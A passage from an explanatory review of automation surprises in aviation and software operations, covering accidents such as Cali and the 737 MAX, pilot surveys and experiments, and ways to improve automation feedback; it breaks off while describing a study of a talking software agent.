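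The controller first cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed Tulua, a radio beacon north of the airport where the approach began. The captain understood this as permission to fly directly to Cali and programmed the computer to do so. The computer then removed all the waypoints between the aircraft and Cali from the display, including Tulua. A runway change causes a similar deletion. The designers had assumed that a pilot who asked to fly directly to a place no longer needed the points on the way. These pilots needed Tulua, and they were still trying to find it on the computer after they had passed it.

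About six minutes before the crash, the captain had entered that direct route. A minute later, the controller offered the crew a different runway, which they could approach straight from the north. They accepted, although this left them little time to prepare and they were too high. At some point in the descent they extended the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that help an aircraft lose height. The captain then asked to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon close to the runway.

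The approach chart identified Rozo by the letter R, so one of the pilots typed R into the computer. The computer listed twelve beacons with that identifier, with the nearest at the top, and the pilot chose the first. It was Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles east-northeast of Cali. Rozo was not on the list. The Colombian government had given both beacons the same letter, but the database could use it for only one. The company that compiled the database had given R to the beacon near the larger city, so a pilot could find Rozo only by typing its full name.

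The aircraft turned left towards Romeo and flew east for about a minute while still descending. Neither pilot was sure where they were. When they turned back towards the runway, there was a mountain in the way. An automatic ground warning sounded about 13 seconds before the end of the voice recording, and the aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

Olson argues that the computer should have treated an instruction to turn away from the destination as ambiguous. A first officer asked to fly to "R" would probably have wondered why the captain wanted to go to Bogotá. The computer did show that the letter had several meanings, but the correct one was not among the twelve it listed. The list may have been more misleading than a plain request for the full name, because a pilot had no reason to think it was incomplete. Aeronautica Civil called choosing the first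 beacon "a logical assumption". As at Strasbourg, the pilot's entry matched his intention, but the computer interpreted it differently.

The best time for a message was after the pilot had selected Romeo but before he activated the new route. It could have given the beacon's full name and city, warned that the route led away from the destination, and explained that Rozo was stored under its full name. The display did give a clue at this stage. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line pointed off the map towards the east-northeast. American Airlines also required a pilot to verify such a change and get the other pilot's approval before activating it, which did not happen. A written message would have been harder to misread than a line and could have prevented the turn if either pilot had read it.

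Once the aircraft had turned east, the crew most urgently needed to know that there was high ground between them and the runway, but their navigation display did not show terrain. According to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the crash was the catalyst for requiring terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft.

The aircraft's ground warning did not prevent the crash. The crew quickly applied full power and raised the nose, but neither pilot remembered that the speedbrakes were still out. An initial performance study estimated that if they had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher where it first hit the trees. It might then have cleared the ridge.

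An alert about the speedbrakes would have given the pilots one more thing to deal with in those 13 seconds. Automatic retraction might have saved that time, and Aeronautica Civil recommended that the FAA consider it. Its investigators could find no reason to use speedbrakes at maximum power, and at least eight types of jet already retracted them automatically. Boeing's engineers warned, however, that on the 757 this could make the nose pitch up or down unexpectedly, so it would have needed careful design.

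The official findings place most of the responsibility on the crew. They list the pilots' inadequate planning and their failure to abandon the approach or return to basic radio navigation among the probable causes, and the deletion of waypoints and the inconsistent names as contributing factors. Boeing had already developed software that kept the intermediate waypoints on the display, but American Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Better communication from the computer could have prevented the wrong turn or made it easier to notice, but it would not have given the crew back the time they lost by accepting a new approach at short notice.

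### An engine failure off San Francisco, 1985

Olson's example of a machine that does not show how close it is to its limits is another China Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747. His account relies on a 1997 book by Charles Billings, a researcher on aviation automation. It is only a few sentences long and gives less detail than the reports on Nagoya and Cali.

The 747 lost power from one engine off the coast of San Francisco while flying too high to stay at that altitude on the other three, and it gradually slowed down. When an engine on one wing fails, the uneven thrust tends to turn and roll the aircraft towards that side. The controls also have less effect as the aircraft slows, so the autopilot had to make larger and larger corrections to keep the wings level. It succeeded for a time, which made the aircraft appear steadier than it was. The crew could not easily tell how much the autopilot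 was correcting.

The crew disconnected the autopilot without knowing what they were about to take over, and they were unprepared for the control inputs they needed to make. The 747 lost 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered. Olson contrasts this with how people tend to fail. A person's performance often worsens gradually, so colleagues have time to notice and help, whereas an automated system may keep working until it suddenly stops.

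Norman's imagined first officer, who remarks that he is having to correct more and more, would have given the captain the necessary warning. An autopilot could do the same by showing how much of its available control it was using and alerting the crew when that amount became unusually high. The crew needed that warning while the aircraft was slowing down, when they still had time to find the cause. The last useful time for a warning was just before they disconnected the autopilot, when it could have shown them which way the aircraft would roll and how much control they would need to stop it.

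The 747 could not stay at its altitude on three engines, so even with either warning the crew would have had to descend or find more thrust. They would also have had to handle the aircraft correctly once they took over. But an early message would have let them respond while the autopilot was still keeping the wings level.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the A300's pilots, who knew about their autopilot and eventually switched it off, the pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 did not know about the system that was pushing their aircraft's nose down. Their Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019 after the same system acted on false information. The two accidents killed 346 people.

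Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX to lower the nose when the aircraft was close to a stall. The system relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing loses lift. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the same surface the autopilot had moved at Nagoya.

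*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports that MCAS acted when the measured angle of attack was above a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. MCAS then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this while those conditions held. Other accounts give about 10 seconds of trim, followed by a five-second pause. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could with their electric trim switches.

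The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS flight-control software used only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would respond to a stall that was not happening. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the company kept the design.

On both flights, the sensor showed a high angle of attack from the beginning. Van Paassen and colleagues reason that a person watching that signal would have suspected the sensor, because the aircraft was gaining speed and climbing normally, which it could not have done in a continuous stall. MCAS did not check the signal against the aircraft's motion, and the pilots could not easily do so because their instruments did not show the angle of attack. Boeing had developed an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but it did not work on about 80% of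 the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the FAA learned of it only afterwards.

Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to recognise an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a fault in which the stabilizer keeps moving when it should not. Pilots already had a checklist that told them to switch off the electric trim in that case. But the faulty sensor also caused alarms and false instrument readings, so the crew were already trying to diagnose several problems by the time the flaps were in and MCAS began to act. MCAS also stopped and started again. Before the first crash, Boeing had not described it by name in the pilots' manuals or training.

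A message could have helped the Lion Air crew at two points. Soon after take-off, it could have warned them that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed and that the aircraft might trim itself nose-down once they retracted the flaps. A crew who understood this could have left the flaps out, which would have kept MCAS inactive, and returned to the airport. When MCAS first acted, a message could have identified it as the cause of the nose-down trim and included the instruction to switch off the electric trim. The crew would have had less time by then, but they would have had the diagnosis that Boeing expected them to make unaided.

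The Ethiopian crash shows why these messages might not have been enough. After the Lion Air crash, the recommended procedure was to switch off the electric trim and use a hand-operated wheel to move the stabilizer back. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel against the air pressure on the tail. When they turned the electric trim back on, MCAS also reactivated and pushed the nose down again. Even if they had been told that MCAS was responsible, they would still have needed to stop it earlier or have a way to move the stabilizer back without reactivating MCAS.

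Some analysts attribute the crashes to a specific engineering mistake with a well-known solution. Engineers often compare several sensors when a false reading could be dangerous, but Boeing did not do this for MCAS. The revised version requires the two angle-of-attack sensors to agree to within 5.5 degrees. The argument is strong for these two accidents, because both began with a false reading from one sensor, and the comparison would very probably have prevented MCAS from acting on it.

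It is hard to defend leaving the design alone on the grounds that the crews could have saved the aircraft by taking the correct action in time. The Lion Air pilots would have had to identify a system that nobody had told them about while dealing with many other alarms. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots took the recommended first step but could not complete the next one. An investigator with months to study a flight may find a way to save it that the crew could not reasonably have found in a few minutes.

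Some human factors researchers think both explanations are too narrow. They see the crashes as an example of a general design failure, in which engineers give a system enough authority to cause a disaster but do not give its operators an adequate way to notice and correct its mistakes. On this view, adding a sensor fixes MCAS but does not prevent the same failure in another system that acts on false information about its situation. These researchers want designers to treat such behaviour as a major hazard in its own right, and to check in safety tests whether operators can detect and stop it.

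Part of the disagreement is about whether the sensor counts as part of the automation. If it doesn't, one could say that MCAS worked as designed and the sensor failed. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that this distinction matters little to operators, who experience any resulting loss of control as an automation failure. They separate basic faults, such as a broken sensor, from failures caused by the design, by poor coordination with the operator, or by several systems interfering with one another. The MAX accidents have features of all four. A second sensor addresses the basic fault, but it does not show pilots what MCAS is doing or make the manual trim wheel usable at high speed.

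Other accidents and incidents also suggest that redundant sensors solve only part of the problem. At Nagoya, investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. On Qantas Flight 72, another case that van Paassen and colleagues describe, electronics mislabeled some data, and the resulting false angle-of-attack values were too brief for the checks to catch. The revision to MCAS included a comparison of sensors, but it also limited the system to one activation during each period of high angle of attack, so that a remaining error would do less damage.

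These cases support the claim that the problem extends beyond one badly designed system, but they give little idea of how common it is. Researchers chose them because something had gone wrong. Accident reports do not include the flights on which similar systems prevented a stall or corrected a pilot's mistake without surprising anyone.

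## How often operators are surprised, and what happens when automation fails

Researchers have surveyed pilots and tested them in simulators to find out how often automation confuses the crew of an ordinary flight. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, did much of the early work. They studied automation surprises, in which the automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected.

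### Surprises on the Boeing 737-300

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) brought together their first studies of the flight management system, their term for the flight management computer, the mode control panel and the associated displays. For a survey published in a journal in 1992, they sent questionnaires to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied (about 15%) had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours.

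Among pilots who had never flown a highly automated aircraft before, 72% agreed on the questionnaire that the automation still did things that surprised them, compared with 42% of those who had. In the same two groups, 54% and 11% respectively agreed that there were modes and features they still did not understand. Only 19 pilots had the earlier experience, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Pilots who remembered a surprise may also have been more likely to reply, which would make surprises look more common than they were.

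The pilots' descriptions of the incidents are more useful than the percentages. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun its descent, and by the time the crew worked out why, its speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves. To get back to the planned path, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

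Vertical navigation, the function that controlled this descent, produced more reports than anything else. In 25 of them, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did.

Another 54 reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required altitude restrictions in different formats. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry" but did not show the correct format, so some crews missed an altitude restriction. This was frustrating, but at least the pilots knew immediately that something was wrong.

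They had no such prompt in the 28 reports about mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, a pilot might select a rate of climb too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed. The system would then switch modes to protect the speed, and the rate of climb could change sharply without any action by the crew.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine procedures, but near the end of their training they still had many of the problems that the experienced pilots had reported.

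### Testing pilots in a simulator

The surveys relied on what pilots remembered, and some situations are so rare that few pilots would have encountered them. Sarter and Woods therefore built a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the problems they had already found. In the study, published in 1994, twenty pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on airline flights, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

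Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering an altitude restriction. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle controls engine thrust, and below 64 knots it would push the thrust levers forward again after a pilot pulled them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake, and two were unsure but said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

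The researchers also asked pilots how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. A pilot might have to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, but seven knew none. This problem had also come up in the survey. A controller had told one crew to stop descending and turn left during their final approach. The crew tried two other modes, but neither would engage, and they eventually switched off all the automatic flight systems.

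Later in the simulated flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft's descent. The system indicated this by removing a pointer and some guidance bars from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the display. This suggests that removing symbols from a display is a poor way to alert pilots, although the researchers did not time the delays precisely.

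Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and then forgot to select the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, and some had been unaware of them. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots were overconfident because they could manage with a few familiar modes and rarely needed the rest. If so, surveys that ask pilots whether they understand their automation will underestimate these gaps.

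The study tested pilots' knowledge more than their flying. They described how they would abandon the take-off but did not have to do it, and a real co-pilot might have caught the mistake. The results show that trained pilots can misunderstand a system they use regularly, but not how often this leads to trouble in flight.

### How often surprises happen and how much harm they do

In a 2017 survey, a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots reported an average of about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of these surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state. Avi-Go's undated article *Automation Surprise* cites a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots experienced about two mode confusions a year each. Vertical navigation was the most common source of confusion.

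Both figures depend on pilots noticing and remembering the event. If the automation changed mode and changed back before anyone noticed, no pilot could report it. But both members of a crew could report the same surprise, so multiplying these figures by the number of pilots would overstate how many flights had one.

Woods and Sarter also found that most breakdowns in coordination had no significant consequences, which they credited largely to the skill of the people involved. Pilots learned which features to avoid, and airlines wrote procedures to work around awkward ones. A surprise became dangerous when it coincided with other problems, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or an unusual situation that the crew had not trained for. Woods and Sarter called the result a "going sour" accident, in which a crew and its automation turn a minor, recoverable event into a serious one through a series of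 small misunderstandings.

Such accidents are rare, but they make up a noticeable share of accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organisation, examined 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997. Poor interaction between the crew and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of them, or about 15 cases. The sample leaves out surprises from which crews recovered, so 20% is not the chance that a surprise will cause an accident. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) describes surprises as a significant safety concern for aviation. That is compatible with the Dutch survey, since an event that is nearly always harmless can still matter if it happens to thousands of pilots every year.

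### Incidents in software

Companies that run large online services use automation to spread traffic between servers, restart failed programs and update their software. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Courtney Nash (2024) examined what happens when these services go wrong. She searched the VOID, a database she runs of more than 10,000 software incident reports, for terms such as "automated", "load balancing" and "retry storm", in which programs overload a struggling service by repeatedly sending it the same requests. The search found 459 reports, and she kept 189 for analysis.

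Nash recorded the role automation played in each incident. Automation could help detect a problem, contribute to it, hinder the repair or form part of the solution, and it often did more than one of these. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the incidents.

This does not mean that automation fails 75% of the time. Companies seldom write a report when software restarts a failed server and no customer notices, so the database leaves out many of automation's successes. The search also missed reports that described the automation in other terms. Automation sometimes helped with the repair, so a person's intervention does not always mean the automation had failed. The figure does show that in a field very different from aviation, responsibility often comes back to people. But Nash did not compare more and less powerful automation, so her results cannot show whether greater power makes this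 more likely.

### The Airbus A320

The early cockpit studies have the same limitation. They covered aircraft of similar design, so they could not show what happens when automation becomes more powerful. The Airbus A320 had more autonomy and authority than these aircraft. Sarter and Woods (1997) collected accounts of surprises from A320 pilots and asked the pilots how they monitored the automation. They then ran a full-mission simulation of the A320, reported in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000).

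Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the aircraft had higher autonomy and coupling.

On a less autonomous aircraft, a mode error is usually a wrong action, or error of commission. When an aircraft can change its own settings, the pilot can also make an error of omission by failing to stop a change the aircraft makes.

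Errors of omission are harder to notice. A pilot who has just pressed a button has a reason to look at the display and knows roughly what it should show. If the automation changes mode because of an instruction from an hour ago, or because it has reached a speed limit, the pilot may have no reason to look. One pilot told Woods and Sarter that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays. For example, a crew might notice that the aircraft had flown through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they had less time to correct the problem.

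Regular checks would catch some of these changes, but pilots do not always make them. AeroSafety World (2010) published a survey of 276 pilots at a US airline that asked how often they checked the automation's mode after an interruption, such as reprogramming the computer. About 62% said they checked at least 86% of the time, while 12% said they checked no more than 60% of the time. Even a pilot who checks 86% of the time misses about one occasion in seven, and the pilots may have overestimated how often they check.

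The A320 studies make it plausible that more autonomy leads to more missed interventions. They are weaker evidence that it leads to more surprises overall or makes wrong actions rarer. To establish either, researchers would need to have pilots of both kinds of aircraft fly comparable scenarios. They would also have to account for differences in training and in how the displays present information, because an A320 differs from a 737 in much more than its autonomy.

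### Experiments with different degrees of automation

Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by changing the automation and keeping the task the same. Linda Onnasch and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments in 2014. They compared degrees of automation, which increase as a machine takes over later stages of a task or does more of the work at each stage. A machine that recommends an action, for example, has a higher degree of automation than one that only analyses information.

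With more automation, people generally performed better and had less work to do when the automation worked properly. But they performed worse when it failed, and their situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening, also declined. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The costs were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

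However, most of the participants were students, so Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the results apply to complex workplaces in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Only four of the 18 studies used other participants, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning present the results of these four studies alongside their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators used four levels of automation for their procedures in a full simulator.

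The table below gives part of their comparison. Each number is a correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and a measure of how people did. A positive number means the measure rose with the degree of automation, and 0 means the comparison found no trend. A dash means they gave no result.

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
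| Military personnel outside their expertise | −0.816 | — | 0 |
| Military personnel with some relevant expertise | 0 | — | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | — | — |
| Nuclear plant operators | 0 | — | 1 |

The lumberjack effect predicts positive numbers in the first column and negative numbers in the other two. Only the airline pilots' routine performance fits this prediction. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, whereas the effect predicts a decline. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that there was little evidence for using the degree of automation to predict how people would perform in complex work.

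Their comparison is a good reason not to apply the student results directly to a cockpit or control room, but it does little to disprove the effect. Only the air traffic controller study has a result for performance after a failure, which is the most important part of the prediction. The correlations are also crude because they use the rank order of the conditions in each study, so even a small difference can produce a perfect correlation of 1. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves doubted this ranking method but followed it for the sake of comparison.

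In a 2020 reply, Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the nuclear experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and to how it assessed situation awareness, and they thought it might have been too small to detect an effect. They also pointed out that some of the operators' own ratings supported the effect. These are reasons to doubt that experiment, but evidence from other experiments with professionals is still missing.

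David Kaber, whose paper had prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's response, agreed that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. But he thought models based on levels of automation were still useful to designers, who should not abandon them without something better. He wanted researchers to develop more detailed versions. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had been refining these models for 65 years, and that more detail would not help if the basic concept was wrong.

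They gave the example of several airlines that adopted policies arranging cockpit automation into fixed levels, then dropped them after trying them in service. Pilots can use the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management computer in many combinations, which do not form a single scale from less to more automation. This complicates any attempt to measure whether surprises increase with a machine's power. One combination may have more authority while another runs for longer without new instructions, so ranking them by power requires deciding how much each property matters.

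In experiments, researchers often make automation fail at random, a fixed number of times, so participants can learn how often it fails but not which situations cause it to fail. Real operators sometimes do learn which situations cause failures, so they may cope better than the experiments suggest, at least with failures they have seen before.

### Differences within one cockpit

Comparing functions on the same aircraft avoids some of these difficulties, because the pilots and their training are the same. In the Dutch survey, surprises were more common when pilots were using more complex flight control modes, among less experienced pilots, and during duty periods of more than eight hours. The finding about complex modes is the most direct evidence from everyday flying that some property of powerful automation is associated with more surprises. It is only a correlation, since pilots may choose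 the complex modes for more demanding parts of a flight.

In the 737-300 survey, vertical navigation was the largest source of surprises, while lateral navigation did not have its own category in Sarter and Woods's list. These were the two most automatic functions on the aircraft, and both could follow a stored plan for a long time without new instructions. The difference suggests that how often a function surprises pilots depends on more than its autonomy.

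The navigation display's map showed pilots the lateral route, but they had no equivalent picture of the planned descent, which is also harder to show because it depends on speed and time as well as position. Even with the map, all six trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty in the simulator when they tried to use lateral navigation to join a course leading away from a radio beacon. They first had to create a waypoint farther along the course because the computer could only fly towards one, and the map did not show this requirement.

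## Improving the feedback that automation gives

An obvious remedy for the Boeing 737-300's surprising descents is to show pilots a picture of the planned path, but extra information does not always help. Many of the crews described so far already had the information they needed somewhere in the cockpit, but did not notice it or did not work out what it meant in time.

### The keyhole problem

Data is available if an operator who knows what to look for can find it. It is observable only if an operator who suspects nothing is likely to notice it and understand what it means for the task. At Nagoya, the stabilizer's position was available on the pedestal but hardly observable to pilots who were looking elsewhere in the dark.

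One common cause of this gap is the keyhole problem, in which an operator has to view a large system one piece at a time through a small screen. Suppose a flight plan fills eight pages on the flight management computer. If a runway change deletes an altitude restriction on page six, a pilot reading page one won't see the change. To find the deletion, the pilot has to suspect it, turn to the right page and remember what used to be there.

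A bigger screen only partly solves this, because the eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze and people still have to read a large display piece by piece. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter makes this criticism of cockpits that rely on pilots looking directly at each indication. Designers can instead keep a small overview beside the detailed page, or mark whatever has changed since the pilot last looked. For the deleted restriction, a line on every page reading "1 altitude limit removed" would probably help more than a screen with room for all 40 waypoints.

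### What the feedback should cover

Operators need to know a machine's current state, the reasons for it, what the machine will do next and how close it is to its limits. The 737-300 pilots' automation changed mode because they had selected too steep a climb. The table shows four messages that could have helped them, with invented numbers.

| Subject | Example | How the pilot could use it |
|---|---|---|
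| Present state | Climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, speed 215 knots and falling | Check the aircraft against the plan |
| Reason | Holding the climb rate selected on the panel | Find the setting responsible |
| Next action | Will change mode in 20 seconds to protect speed | Select a gentler climb first |
| Nearness to limit | 5 knots above the speed that triggers the change | Judge how much room is left |

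When automation reports only the current state of a system, the crew can be left to work out under pressure what it means and what it could lead to. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes an American Airlines MD-82 that took off from St. Louis in 2007 with an engine starter valve stuck open. A cockpit light indicated the fault, but the pilots were unsure how to interpret it and did not turn to the checklist. The open valve caused an engine fire, and the first officer appeared surprised that a stuck valve could lead to one.

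The crew of Qantas Flight 32 received far more messages, but the messages did not help them much more. In 2010 an engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the pilots worked through alerts, often with instructions to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually they set the instructions aside and worked out which systems they could still use, which they had to do before they could plan the emergency landing. They landed successfully.

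The alerting system treated each fault separately, but the crew needed to know what the aircraft as a whole could still do. Mosier and colleagues point out that the system could not adapt its instructions to the situation. More messages of the same kind would have made the crew's work harder, even if all of them had been true.

### Mode changes that pilots can notice without looking

Cockpits usually indicate a mode change by altering a short label on the primary flight display. Olson links many mode errors to these indications failing to capture pilots' attention. Few mode changes are urgent enough to justify a louder alarm, which would capture attention but interrupt everything else. Sarter recommends signals that people can notice while continuing another task, and that give them some idea of what has happened before they decide whether to look.

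Such a signal can be delivered through peripheral vision, which is good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. Nikolic and Sarter tested this in *Peripheral visual feedback*. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator while the researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Some pilots had the ordinary labels, some had more conspicuous ones, and some had a strip of coloured light across the bottom of both monitors.

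In *Good vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter used small vibrating devices on the pilot's wrist instead. A vibration on the inner wrist indicated one kind of mode change, and one on the outer wrist indicated another. Some pilots had only the vibrations, while others also had the ordinary labels.

Pilots detected more of the changes with either type of cue than with the ordinary labels alone, and they flew the planned path and spotted other traffic just as well. The advantage of touch was greatest when pilots were busiest. Under those conditions, pilots detected nearly every change by touch, while those with the peripheral visual cues still missed many. A later study found that peripheral visual cues are much less effective against a moving background of similar colours, which is typical of a modern cockpit.

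Sarter also reports that pilots sometimes confused the two kinds of change, misidentifying one of 576 changes with the visual cues and seven of 168, or about 4%, with the vibrations. This does not make the visual cues better overall, since pilots cannot misidentify a change they never noticed.

Pilots in these experiments had to distinguish only two kinds of change, which came often enough for them to expect. A real cockpit has many more modes, and weeks might pass between vibrations that mattered. Touch therefore seems best suited to drawing attention, with a visual display to show what has changed. IEEE Spectrum's *How should a self-driving car tell you it needs you to take over?* describes a similar proposal for cars, in which a vibration would shift the driver's attention to a display projected in their view, which would give more information.

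Operators can also feel which mode they are in if they have to do something physical to stay in it. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton, in *The prevention of mode errors through sensory feedback*, had people edit text with a program in which the same keys either inserted text or moved around the document. Participants changed mode with a keyboard or a foot pedal, with or without a visual indicator. The pedal and the visual indicator both reduced errors, but the pedal was more effective. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to hold down worked better than one that stayed down by itself. This method works well for modes that a person selects, but it cannot prevent surprises from a machine that changes its own mode.

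### Pictures of the planned descent

A vertical situation display shows the flight from the side, with distance on the horizontal axis and altitude on the vertical axis. It can show the aircraft, the terrain ahead, the altitude restrictions and the planned descent in one picture, so pilots no longer have to build that picture from numbers on several pages.

How much this helps depends on which path the display draws. In the earlier example of a descent to 12,000 feet, the crew had programmed the restriction correctly but left 20,000 in the panel's window. A display that drew only the programmed path would reassure the crew by showing a descent to 12,000 feet, which the aircraft was not going to make. The display would need to draw the path the current settings would produce, so the crew could see the aircraft leveling off at 20,000 feet and missing the restriction.

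At Strasbourg, too, although a line based on the approach chart would have looked fine, one based on the active mode would have been about four times as steep as the crew intended and would have ended in the mountain.

Showing a realistic three-dimensional scene may hurt users' performance, even though they tend to like it. *Naive realism*, a paper on tactical displays for the US Navy, describes a series of studies in which users strongly preferred realistic displays and expected to perform better with them, but performed worse. It attributes this mismatch to misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic scenes. Pilots' enthusiasm for a new display is therefore weak evidence that it will help them.

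Realistic views may also hold too much of the operator's attention. *Visual Displays and Cognitive Tunneling* (Thomas and Wickens, 2001) defines cognitive tunneling as a tendency to focus on certain areas of a display and overlook information outside them, and cites earlier research suggesting that more immersive views encourage it. A plain side view, by contrast, makes a missed altitude restriction easy to see.

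### Comparing the pilot's goals with the machine's

All these displays leave the pilot to spot a conflict. The Agenda Manager, a research prototype from Oregon State University, was an attempt to make software do this. *Development and Evaluation of an Aid to Facilitate Agenda Management*, by Funk, Cha and colleagues, describes how it identified the pilot's goals from the clearances that pilots normally repeat back to controllers over the radio. Speech recognition software converted each reply into a goal, such as descending to 9,000 feet, and the Agenda Manager compared that goal with the autopilot's settings.

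If the pilot said 9,000 but set the autopilot to 8,000, the software showed an amber message. It also monitored progress towards each goal and checked the aircraft's systems for faults. It listed goals and faults together in order of priority, with critical problems in red at the top. A goal that needed no attention appeared in grey without comment, to avoid distracting the pilot. Funk and Braune (1999), in *The AgendaManager*, explain that they kept the aid passive to leave the pilot in control and avoid adding work.

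Ten airline pilots took part in the evaluation, but the researchers used the first two to refine the scenarios and fix problems. Each pilot flew two 30-minute scenarios in a simplified simulator, one with the Agenda Manager and the other with a model of a conventional alerting system. The researchers introduced goal conflicts and system faults during the flights. The table gives some of the average results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05.

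| Measure | Agenda Manager | Conventional alerts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | .057 |
| Time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 seconds | 53.6 seconds | .082 |
| Correct priority between flying and system faults | 72% | 46% | .031 |
| Time with all functions satisfactory | 65% | 52% | .025 |
| Time to correct a system fault | 19.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds | .981 |

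The first result is the most relevant to coordination, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Oregon State University's *The AgendaManager* (1997) calls it both "suggestive" and statistically significant, but the paper's table supports only "suggestive". With so few pilots, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 30 percentage points.

The design of the comparison also favoured the Agenda Manager. The researchers introduced conflicts that they had taught the pilots to recognise but that the conventional system was not designed to detect. The Agenda Manager's software also recorded the results and judged whether each function was satisfactory, so its messages directed pilots towards the standard it used to score them. The experiment shows that the idea can work in a simplified setting, but Funk and colleagues wanted a test in a full simulator.

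Past accidents suggest where such software would and would not help. At Cali, it might have caught the turn towards Romeo if it had inferred that the pilots meant Rozo. At Strasbourg, the captain gave the intended descent angle in his briefing, so software that relied on clearances would not have had it. At Nagoya, a message that the autopilot was commanding a climb would have repeated what the captain had already read on the display.

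The software would also miss a misheard clearance. If a controller says 9,000 and the pilot both repeats and enters 8,000, the pilot's apparent goal matches the machine's, so the software detects no conflict and the controller has to catch the mistake. Funk and colleagues had experimented with inferring goals from the pilot's actions as well as speech, but left this out of the version they tested. Software that inferred more goals would catch more conflicts, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, and pilots who get many false alarms learn to ignore them.

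### Agents that speak

Machines can also give feedback through speech. A pilot can listen while looking at something else, and a spoken sentence can include more detail than a vibration. *Can we talk?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a talking software agent would improve performance in a game resembling an air traffic display. Players had to clear coloured squares before the squares collided or reached the centre of the screen.

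The 24 participants were university staff and students. The researchers divided them into four groups of six, which differed in how much of the work the agent did. Each person played for ten minutes with no messages, ten with text messages and ten with the same messages in a synthetic voice.

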